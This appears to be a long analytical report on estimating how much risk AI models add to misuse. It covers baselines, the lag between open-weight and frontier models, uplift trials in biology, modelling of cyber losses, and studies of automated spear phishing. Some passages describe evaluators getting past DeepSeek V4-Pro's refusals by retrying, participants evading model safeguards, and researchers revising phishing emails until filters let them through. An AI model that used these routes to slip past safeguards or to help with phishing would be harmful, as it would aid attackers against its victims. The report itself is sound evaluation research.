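With a fixed baseline, evaluators can also attribute risk to a model that did not add it. For example, novices might succeed 15% of the time with a weak new model, five percentage points more than with search. But a malicious user who could get the open-weight model would have no reason to switch to the new one. Safeguards on the new model might burden its developer considerably and prevent almost nothing.

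A moving baseline can understate risk when several developers make the same decision. Suppose the success rate is 10% with only web search, and two developers each finish a model that would raise it to 24%. If each expects the other to release and includes that model in its baseline, each calculates that its own release adds nothing. Both release, and the success rate rises by 14 percentage points, but neither developer reports an increase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. Counting only models that people can already use would prevent the circular reasoning, but the developer that released second would still report no increase.

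A fixed baseline avoids this problem because the 14 points appear in both reports. It tracks how far the total has moved, which a government needs to know when deciding how much to spend on defences. The Forum acknowledges that a fixed standard is consistent and gives clear benchmarks. It objects that such a standard could handicap a developer whose competitors use weaker safeguards, that developers might be unable to sustain it without industry-wide or international standards, and that real threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. The Forum's members would have to meet a fixed standard, so they have an interest in the first two objections, but both seem reasonable.

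Evaluators can partly correct for changes in the baseline that AI did not cause. Suppose novices with only a search engine used to succeed 10% of the time, but cheaper laboratory equipment has raised that to 13%. If novices using a new model succeed 24% of the time, comparing them with the old baseline would attribute to AI three points that came from the equipment. Testing a new search-only group under present conditions gives a difference of 11 points, which is the effect of AI alone. This requires keeping AI tools out of the search-only group, which is becoming difficult.

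### Reporting both

A developer could report the result under both types of baseline instead of choosing one. In the example, it would report that the new model raises the success rate by 14 points over web search and by two points over the best open-weight model. From the two figures, a reader could work out that AI had raised the rate by 12 points before this release. A reader who saw only the 14-point figure might overestimate how much withholding the model would achieve.

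Reporting the increase over both baselines would have made the risk creep visible. The tenth developer would have reported an increase of 20% over the existing risk and 519% over the original. Its release would still have passed a rule that applied only to the 20%, so someone would also have to set a limit on the total. Suppose that limit was three times the original risk. Six releases would bring the total to 2.99 times the original, and the seventh would exceed the limit. The seventh developer could fairly complain that its model raised the risk by the same 20% as each of the six already released. If it alone withheld its model, a less careful competitor might release a similar one the following month. A limit on the total therefore needs more than better reporting. It needs either an agreement between developers or a government that can enforce it.

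The smaller figure is also much harder to measure. A trial needs about 110 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 24% at the usual 5% significance level, but roughly 7,000 in each group to detect the difference between 22% and 24%. Few developers could run a trial that large, so most would probably have to estimate the smaller figure from automated tests. They should say so, because the smaller figure is the one that would support a decision to release.

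Despite these limits, reporting both figures seems clearly better than reporting one. The two apply to different decisions, and a developer that has tested a model against recent competitors can often add a search-only group with modest extra effort. The developer should also date the post-AI figure and name the models compared, since that figure can go out of date within months.

### How fast the moving baseline rises

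In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI estimated how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch used its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model overall had not been significantly better. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch had earlier estimated a gap of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

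The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. When Epoch required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the older closed model, the lag grew to six months. Epoch also thinks its method tends to understate the gap, because open-weight models seem to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

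The baseline rose considerably over this period. A model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in May 2025 scored 142 on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot, another Chinese company, released in April 2026, scored 152. Downloadable models therefore improved in eleven months by slightly more than the gap between them and the frontier.

A general index may be a poor guide to a particular kind of misuse. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, estimates the lag for cyberattacks. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and on simulated networks. On the narrow tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the 32-step corporate network described above, it got about as far as Claude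 Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It considers the simulated-network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than narrow tasks.

Safeguards did little to slow AISI's testers, who got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of narrow tasks by repeating the attempt a few times. The open-weight models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro made less progress. A baseline that includes only the best success rate doesn't account for the many more attempts attackers may be able to afford with a cheaper model.

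The lag has not shrunk on every measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model. Epoch used its own cyber index, so the higher figure does not by itself show that the lag has grown since July.

A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the frontier moves quickly. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), since renamed CAISSI, judged in a 2026 assessment that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In a joint preliminary assessment in July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026)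 also found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks.

A lag of four to seven months is short enough for the verdict to change between two assessments. If an open-weight model that also raised novices' success rate to 24% appeared six months after the new model in the example, the new model's added risk would fall from two percentage points to zero, even though novices would still succeed 24% of the time. A developer that failed a post-AI test could therefore sometimes pass it later without changing its model.

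AISI describes the months-long lag between closed and open-weight models as time in which defenders can use the most capable closed systems to prepare, before attackers can get similar abilities without the same safeguards. If a developer immediately published the parameters of one of those closed systems, defenders would lose that time, even if a later comparison with the open-weight models of the day found that the release added no risk.

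## Measuring what a model adds

Evaluators usually start with a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. A few then run a trial to test whether people do better with the model than without it, and fewer still convert the result into expected deaths or financial losses. Each step brings the evidence closer to marginal risk but adds assumptions that are harder to test. Most published trials concern biology, where developers worry that a model could help a beginner produce a dangerous pathogen.

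### What a benchmark measures

The non-profit SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% without human help. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities.

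These scores compare a model with an expert, so they measure the model's capability. They do not measure whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or be able to carry out a right one. There is also no control group, so an evaluator cannot tell from the scores how far the same beginner would have got with a search engine.

Some benchmark questions are also unlike anything an attacker would face. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, gives the example of a test whose designers inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked models to find them. A real attacker could read the correct version. Epoch AI concludes that a low score on such benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, whereas a high score is highly ambiguous. This seems right, since a model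 that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide someone through it, but answering them correctly doesn't show that it can.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, analysed such benchmarks for the research organisation RAND to find out what AI can do now that it could not do before. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In a common version of it, the chance of a correct answer is

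1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the question, and a how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit better has a 73% chance. But if the first model is already four units above the difficulty, the same improvement raises the chance only from 98.2% to 99.3%. The question has become nearly useless for telling the two models apart.

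Ellison and colleagues found that many biology tasks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder tasks still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers expect to matter for real-world risks. An average score can hide such gains. Suppose every recent model solves the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, and a new model solves 15 of the other 20 where its predecessor solved five. The overall score rises only from 85% to 95%, even though the new model solves three times as many of the tasks that still separate models.

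The RAND analysis is therefore better evidence of what models have gained than the headline scores. But the link between those harder tasks and real attacks is still theoretical, and the results come from models alone, not from people using them.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have a model with people who do not. Researchers recruit participants who resemble the threat actor in skill and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group gets ordinary tools, usually the internet, and the other group gets the same tools plus the model. Everyone attempts the same task, and ideally the assessor who scores the results does not know which participants had the model. The difference between the two groups' results is an estimate of what the model added.

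Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may differ from people who don't. They might be more confident with technology, for example, and would have done better even without the model. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, and more evenly as the groups get larger.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy task, which is safer but requires similar skills. How much they can learn about risk from a trial depends on how similar the proxy is to building a weapon.

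The word "uplift" causes some confusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that safety researchers use it for dangerous gains in ability, while others use it for any improvement in human performance. The paper recommends describing each trial by its AI system, outcome, population and counterfactual (what participants would use instead). These details are easily lost when people report only whether a model "provides uplift".

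### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest and longest trial of novices doing complex biology in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a Massachusetts non-profit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory methods. The trial ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

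The team randomly assigned 77 people to a group with the internet and frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control group with the internet alone. Both groups had four hours of training in using language models beforehand. The models ran without safety classifiers. The team blocked AI tools in the control group, including AI summaries in search results. The staff who assessed the work did not know who had used a model.

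The team's preregistered main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

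The trial had little statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had planned for. They had assumed success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the success rate observed in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is more informative about the difference in percentage points. A standard calculation from the same counts gives a 95% interval for that difference, from about 10 points lower with models to about 7 points higher. The results are fairly good evidence against a rise of 10 points or more for these people, tasks and models. They don't rule out a rise from 6.6% to 13%, which would double the number of successful novices.

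After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the probability of any improvement at 85.5%. For the core sequence, the same method gave 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect. The analysis is also weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

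There were other signs of a benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among participants who attended at least 35 sessions. But excluding people who missed sessions weakens the protection that random assignment gives, and with several tasks to compare, one might well look significant by chance. The model group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps the team tracked, but those steps are not independent, since anyone who reached a late step had already completed the earlier ones.

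A modest benefit is probably the best reading of all this, but "no uplift" and "a doubling" both remain possible.

### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on manual skill and visual judgement, which people learn by watching and practising. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People who used the models more did not do better at the cell task. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

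Hong and colleagues also found that the models frequently produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told the Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In a later study, noted in Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' transcripts and also found frequent incorrect advice. They took this as a sign that a lack of practical skill was not the only barrier.

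If wrong advice was the main problem, a more accurate model could help novices considerably more. If the main problem was their lack of manual skill, better answers would make less difference. The transcripts suggest that accuracy mattered at least somewhat, so the 2025 result is a poor guide to how much current models would help.

The trial's relation to a real attack is also uncertain. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. They split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. These choices could make the success rates, and perhaps the effect of the models, higher in the trial than in a real attack. But Epoch AI notes that real attackers may have more time and motivation than volunteers, so a short trial could also underestimate uplift.

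### Trials before and since

The best-known early trials, from 2024, tested planning rather than laboratory work. RAND asked 15 teams to plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. OpenAI gave 100 participants research tasks related to creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were, and describes OpenAI's result as at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant.

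*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) collects these results and several later ones, and expresses each as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. The table below adds the trials from Hong and colleagues and from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

| Trial | Participants | Task | Ratio | Statistically significant? |
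|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | 0.94 | No |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 100 | Research related to biological threats | 1.15 | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not given | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.1 | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | 2.5 | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Biology problems on a computer | About 3.4 | Yes |
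| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Core laboratory sequence | 0.79 | No |

Uplift may have grown as models improved, as the first four rows suggest, but the trials had different tasks and scoring, and the estimates are unstable. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, it also retested Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The older model's ratio was 1.5 this time, which was not significant, instead of 2.1.

Zhang and colleagues, from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found the clearest uplift. They gave novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28%, compared with 5% for the internet-only group.

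The team reported that, overall, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, or roughly 3.4 times as high. The effect is large either way, but applying 4.16 directly to the success rate would overstate it.

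The study also had weaknesses that Hong and colleagues avoided. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between working with and without models, in a fixed rather than random order. These ten did most of the task types, so much of the evidence comes from very few people. A few participants found some of the test questions posted online in full, and the team could not entirely rule out that people in the control condition used outside AI tools.

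Differences in the tasks may explain why the two teams got such different results. Better models can't, because both teams relied largely on the same generation, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. On a computer, a novice can often copy a model's answer into the answer box, and the models working alone frequently beat the novices who used them. In a laboratory, a novice who has a correct answer still has most of the work to do.

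Models made no difference on just one set of tasks, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues think this was because they had given every participant the published paper that explained the underlying method. If they are right, the models had mainly been helping people find the right source on the other tasks, and that help added nothing once the baseline included the source. The evidence is limited, however, because the team accidentally left out part of the instructions for these tasks.

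### Choices that change the result

Most trials are too small to detect a moderate effect, especially when few people succeed, and recruiting more participants is laborious. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a pre-release model with internet access for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", the participants who play the attacker. Dividing these among the four fields and three experimental groups left an average of 44 per group in each field.

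The control group causes a different problem, because ordinary search engines now include AI. Hong's team blocked these features with firewalls, while Zhang's team told participants to use a search tab without AI summaries. Both trials measured what language models add to an internet without them, which is close to a pre-AI baseline. Neither shows what a new model adds to the AI that people already have.

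If people in the control group use AI anyway, the trial will underestimate AI's effect. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 24% with it. If a fifth of the control group used a model, that group's success rate would be 12.8%, and the measured difference would fall from 14 percentage points to about 11. Only four of Hong's 76 control participants reported using AI, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

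The participants' expertise also affects the result. Novices far outnumber trained biologists, so a small gain among novices could create many new threat actors. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues make a similar argument about experts. So a trial that finds no uplift among novices could miss a larger effect on people who were already closer to being able to cause harm.

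Models working alone often outperformed novices who had their help. Uplift could therefore increase as people learn when to trust a model, even if nobody releases a better one.

Researchers must also decide whether to leave safeguards on. Hong and colleagues tested models without safety classifiers, so their result applies to cases where safeguards have failed. Zhang and colleagues left safeguards on and reported that 89.6% of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. This is worrying, but it does not measure how much the safeguards reduced success. A trial would need to compare one group with the safeguards to another without them to measure that.

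Finally, trials take so long that models improve before the results appear. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks of the trial. Testing a model before its release, as in the study with 527 red teams, reduces the delay but requires the developer's cooperation.

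### Making uplift a standard metric

Vaccaro and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, want developers to measure uplift as routinely as they now report benchmark scores. They propose the ratio used in the table above as the standard metric:

U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

One recommended study design compares at least three groups: people with ordinary tools, people with AI, and AI alone. Comparing the last two groups shows whether people contributed anything or merely passed on the model's work. Researchers would register their plans in advance, and government AI safety institutes would run secure registries for sensitive studies.

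Vaccaro and colleagues argue that in safety research, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, which is the error scientists try hardest to avoid in most research. They therefore say a trial should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter. If the result isn't significant, they advise testing whether the effect is small enough to dismiss, instead of treating the lack of significance as evidence of safety.

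The choice of that smallest effect determines what Hong's trial can establish. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example. Starting from a success rate of 6.6%, a trial would need roughly 55 people in each group to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold increase, and about 530 in each to detect a doubling. Hong and colleagues had 76 and 77, enough to detect a fivefold increase, and the upper limit of their interval, 2.62, is well below five. The trial therefore excludes a fivefold increase but not a doubling. Which of the two should be the threshold for concern depends on how much harm the additional successes would cause, and the trial data alone can't determine that.

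The ratio can't rise much when many people in the control group already succeed. In Hong's cell task, 55% of the control group succeeded, so even a model that made everyone succeed would have a ratio of only 1.8. Epoch AI noticed a related problem in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. People with only the internet scored 25%, and the threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold increase. If scores stop at 100%, nobody could reach that threshold, since five times 25% is 125%. Anthropic had not published the range of its scores, so readers could not tell whether the threshold made sense.

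The opposite extreme is a zero baseline, when nobody in a trial's control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the resulting infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new capability. But if none of ten people in the control group succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, so a small trial could easily produce the warning by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to report the scores of all three groups, which helps, but readers also need to know how large the groups were.

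Vaccaro and colleagues also argue that a ratio allows comparisons between different tasks. That claim is doubtful when one trial measures success and another scores written plans. If one plan scores 20 and another scores 50, the ratio is 2.5, but neither plan can work if both contain a fatal error.

New models appear faster than anyone can run trials, so the proposal includes a way to predict uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would fit a statistical model to past trials, use it to estimate each new AI model's uplift, and save human trials for spot checks or worrying predictions. This would be much cheaper, but few good trials exist. The predictions would also have to allow for large differences between tasks, since the same generation of AI helped novices greatly on a computer and perhaps only slightly, if at all, in a laboratory. Once models solve nearly every question in a benchmark,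 as Ellison and colleagues found for many biology tasks, researchers can no longer use its scores to predict further increases in uplift.

### From uplift to expected deaths

Even a perfect trial would show only how many participants succeeded at a task. Estimating marginal risk also requires judging how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed, and how much damage they would do. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* attempts such an estimate for an attacker acting alone.

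Its author, Luca Righetti, who later became a senior author of the laboratory trial, starts with two hypothetical findings. In the first, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. In the second, AI produces significant results in a study of the operational side of an attack. He estimates from historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events that, if both findings held, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. He equates this to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages.

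The ratio is six, and the difference is half a percentage point, or one additional epidemic every 200 years. If the 10,000 deaths are those due to the increase, each epidemic would kill an average of two million people:

0.005 × 2,000,000 = 10,000

The answer depends as much on this average as on the increase in probability. If AI raised the probability by only 0.05 points, the result would be 1,000 expected deaths. If the average epidemic also killed 200,000 people instead of two million, the result would be 100. If both figures were three times the original estimates, the result would be 90,000. An evaluator could reach any of these numbers from the same trial.

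GovAI reports that subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median ranges, and that all the forecasts were highly uncertain. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, although people who have just read an estimate tend to stay close to it. The historical record offers little help in checking the result, because 50 years without such an epidemic would barely distinguish a yearly probability of 0.1% from one of 0.6%. The chance of seeing none in that time would be 95% at the lower probability and 74% at the higher.

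The laboratory trial is a rare chance to check the kind of judgement these estimates rely on. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict its results. Hong and colleagues report that the forecasters expected a success rate on the core sequence of 12% without models and 27% with them, an increase of 15 percentage points. In the trial, the success rate was 1.4 points lower with AI.

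Replacing such a forecast with a measurement can change an estimate of annual deaths from thousands to zero. If expected deaths rose in proportion to the share of novices who gain the ability, with 10 percentage points corresponding to 10,000 deaths a year, the forecast would imply 15,000 deaths, the trial's central result none, and the upper end of its interval about 7,000. These figures aren't estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models, because the tasks in the trial were not equivalent to making influenza and the relationship may not be proportional. The forecasters were also predicting what students would do in a laboratory over eight weeks, which is probably easier to judge than how many people would start an epidemic.

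### Nine models of cyberattacks

The December 2025 cyber study by Murray and colleagues, from the non-profit SaferAI and other organisations, goes further in connecting test scores with harm. For each of nine kinds of attack, they first estimated yearly losses with little or no use of AI. They divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods.

The next step linked the estimates to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test whether a model can solve security exercises and find or exploit flaws in software. Experts estimated how well attackers would do with a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, giving a range for each of the four factors in the risk formula. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly drew a value from each range and combined the values, producing a distribution of possible yearly losses instead of a single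 figure.

For seven of the nine kinds of attack, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of the time than without it. The estimates were significantly higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

"Seven out of nine" is a count of estimates, not experimental results. The human experts covered only one of the nine, in a Delphi study: each gave figures, discussed the disagreements with the others, and then gave revised figures. The results for the full set depend on simulated experts, whose answers one human specialist checked for implausible values. If the simulated experts share a mistaken belief about what AI can do for attackers, the mistake could appear in all nine results.

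Human and simulated experts gave similar estimates of probabilities. They differed more on quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, for which the simulated experts often expected much less uplift. The simulated experts also gave lower estimates of total risk, and the gap widened as the benchmark tasks became harder. A team that used only human experts might therefore have found more added risk. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges, which could make the results look more certain than the human estimates would justify.

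The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities and the effect of more capable AI. Multiplying the four factors makes these disagreements larger. If one expert thinks AI raises each factor by 20%, the total risk roughly doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1). If another thinks it raises each by 50%, the total is about five times the baseline (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Neither estimate for a single factor seems extreme, but the two experts would probably disagree about whether the AI was safe to release.

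Murray and colleagues accept that the numbers are uncertain but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. This is an advantage over calling a risk "significant", because two people can agree on that word while imagining very different losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* adds that people can see when a numerical prediction is wrong. If a team predicts a tenfold rise in damages and yearly losses hardly change, the team has good reason to revise its estimates.

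This check is more practical for cybercrime than for biological attacks, because cybercrime causes large losses every year. But those losses also change as more business moves online and as defences improve, and there is currently little data on harm that investigators can trace directly to AI. An analyst who compared one year's losses with the next would still have to estimate what the losses would have been without AI.

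## Social engineering: fluent deception against a large existing supply

Social engineering means deceiving people into giving up money, access or information. In phishing, a common form, a criminal sends a message that seems to come from someone the recipient trusts. Language models write such messages well, but criminals sent huge numbers of them before chatbots existed. How much risk a model adds therefore depends on whether the work of writing these messages limited criminals.

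In a phishing operation, the criminal chooses targets, writes messages, delivers them, gets people to respond, and turns the responses into money. Choosing targets and writing messages take much more work in spear phishing, where the criminal tailors each message to its recipient, than in a generic campaign, where everyone receives the same text.

### Choosing targets and writing to them

Generic phishing took little effort long before language models. One person could write a message, or copy an old one, and send it to thousands of people. A model that improves the text saves that person very little work.

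*Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes manual spear phishing as time-consuming, because the attacker had to research the target and understand the target's language and computer systems. This may be why such attacks are rare. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Barracuda Networks, a security company, that spear phishing accounts for only 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is roughly right, a tool that made spear phishing take as little work as generic phishing could add a lot of risk.

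Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built such a tool for research. It searched the web for information about each person, compiled a profile, and wrote and sent an email without human help. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of participants, although participants had told the researchers their university and field, which made them easier to identify. Doing the same work by hand for four people took the team an average of 34 minutes per person, including about 23 minutes of research. The tool cost roughly four cents per email.

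Czybik's team gave its system only the email addresses of 7,741 employees of a German university. The system found public information linked to 4,010 of them, so an attacker relying on this method could not have personalised emails to almost half the staff. People with the longest profiles clicked significantly less often than those with short or medium ones. Emails based on long profiles reused fewer of the specific details, which may have made them less convincing.

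Models have therefore made it very easy to research people with some public presence and write to them. They have helped less with identifying which people are worth deceiving. Both systems worked from a list of addresses that the researchers already had, and neither checked who controlled a company's payments or had savings to lose.

### Getting messages delivered

A filter that checks the sender's address treats human-written and machine-written messages alike, but one that looks for known phishing text is likely to miss more of the machine-written ones, because a model can write a different message for every recipient. Heiding and colleagues expect this variation to make text-matching filters obsolete.

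Equal treatment of human and model emails is also little comfort if the filter stops almost nothing. Czybik and colleagues ran their 3,949 emails, some written by people and some by models, through the university's commercial filter, and it flagged one. They point out that defenders can do better once a campaign is under way and they recognise a feature the messages share, such as the senders' names. An attacker also still needs accounts and domains to send from, which a model does not supply.

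Neither experiment's click rates account for email filters. Czybik's team had the university exempt the test emails from filtering. Many email programs blocked the first generic messages from Heiding's team, so the team revised them until they got through. This revision probably made generic phishing look more effective than it usually is.

Models can also improve filters. Heiding's team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It identified 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. But 18 legitimate emails are far too few to show that the model is safe to use as a filter. Even if it flagged 10% of legitimate emails, which few offices would accept, it would have a 15% chance of flagging none in a sample that small.

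### One experiment, three results

Heiding's team tested its emails on 101 people, mostly recruited around universities, whom it randomly assigned to four groups of about 25. The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers would record whether they clicked a link. The click rate was 12% for the generic emails, 54% for both the human expert's emails and the fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked.

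The automated emails raised the click rate by 42 percentage points over generic phishing but did no better than the human expert's emails. The 42-point gain applies to a criminal with no skill in spear phishing, who would otherwise have sent something like the generic email. An intelligence service would have used an expert, so automation would not have raised its click rate.

The experiment is good evidence that automated spear phishing beats generic phishing, but it cannot establish that the tool was as good as the expert, even though their percentages matched. With groups this small, a standard calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 65 percentage points for the gain over generic emails. For the difference between the automated emails and the expert's, the interval runs from about 28 points worse to 28 points better.

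Cost is a third measure. If two emails work equally well, but one takes half an hour of skilled work and the other costs four cents, the second is more dangerous because an attacker can send far more like it. In the risk formula, the model would then raise the number of attempts without changing the chance of success.

The saving was smaller in the experiment itself, however, because the expert sent the same email to all 25 people in that group. It invited them to join an interdisciplinary research project, which suited an audience of students and researchers. If the email took half an hour to write, that was a little over a minute per recipient. Heiding's team says that a shared email like this would probably not work on a larger and more varied audience. But the result shows that criminals can get much of the benefit of personalisation by choosing a group with a common interest, which they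 could do before language models.

### Later experiments

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the study and reports the same click rates for 101 participants, so it should not count as a second trial.

Czybik's experiment provides much more data. The team sent the emails as part of the university's regular phishing training, after warning staff that training was coming. It used only open-weight models on its own hardware to write the personalised emails. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote personalised emails to 100 people, spending at most five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

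The click rates were 4.1% for generic emails by people, 3.7% for a generic email by a model, 10.0% for personalised emails by models, and 24.2% for the researcher's personalised emails. The two generic results most clearly support the view that fluent text adds little by itself, because the model's email had no higher a click rate than an old password-reset template.

| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
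|---|---|---|
| Click rate of automated personalised emails | 54% | 10% |
| Difference from generic emails by people | +42 points | +6 points |
| Difference from the human expert | 0 | −14 points |
| Expert's time per personalised email | 34 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Cost per automated email | 4 cents | 3 cents |

The two studies found different results for how automated emails compare with an expert's. One likely reason is that Czybik's researcher wrote each person an individual email, while Heiding's expert sent everyone the same one. The models also differed. Czybik and colleagues chose small models that an attacker could run privately, and a brief trial with ChatGPT produced better profiles, so they regard their 10% as a lower bound.

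They also report that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this figure is probably too high. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most people who received a generic one had none. The team also sent generic emails to 600 people who had public information. Their click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6% depending on the subgroup and the email, and averaged about 6%. Compared with that average, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of less than two. The emails also differed in subject, which may account for some of this gain.

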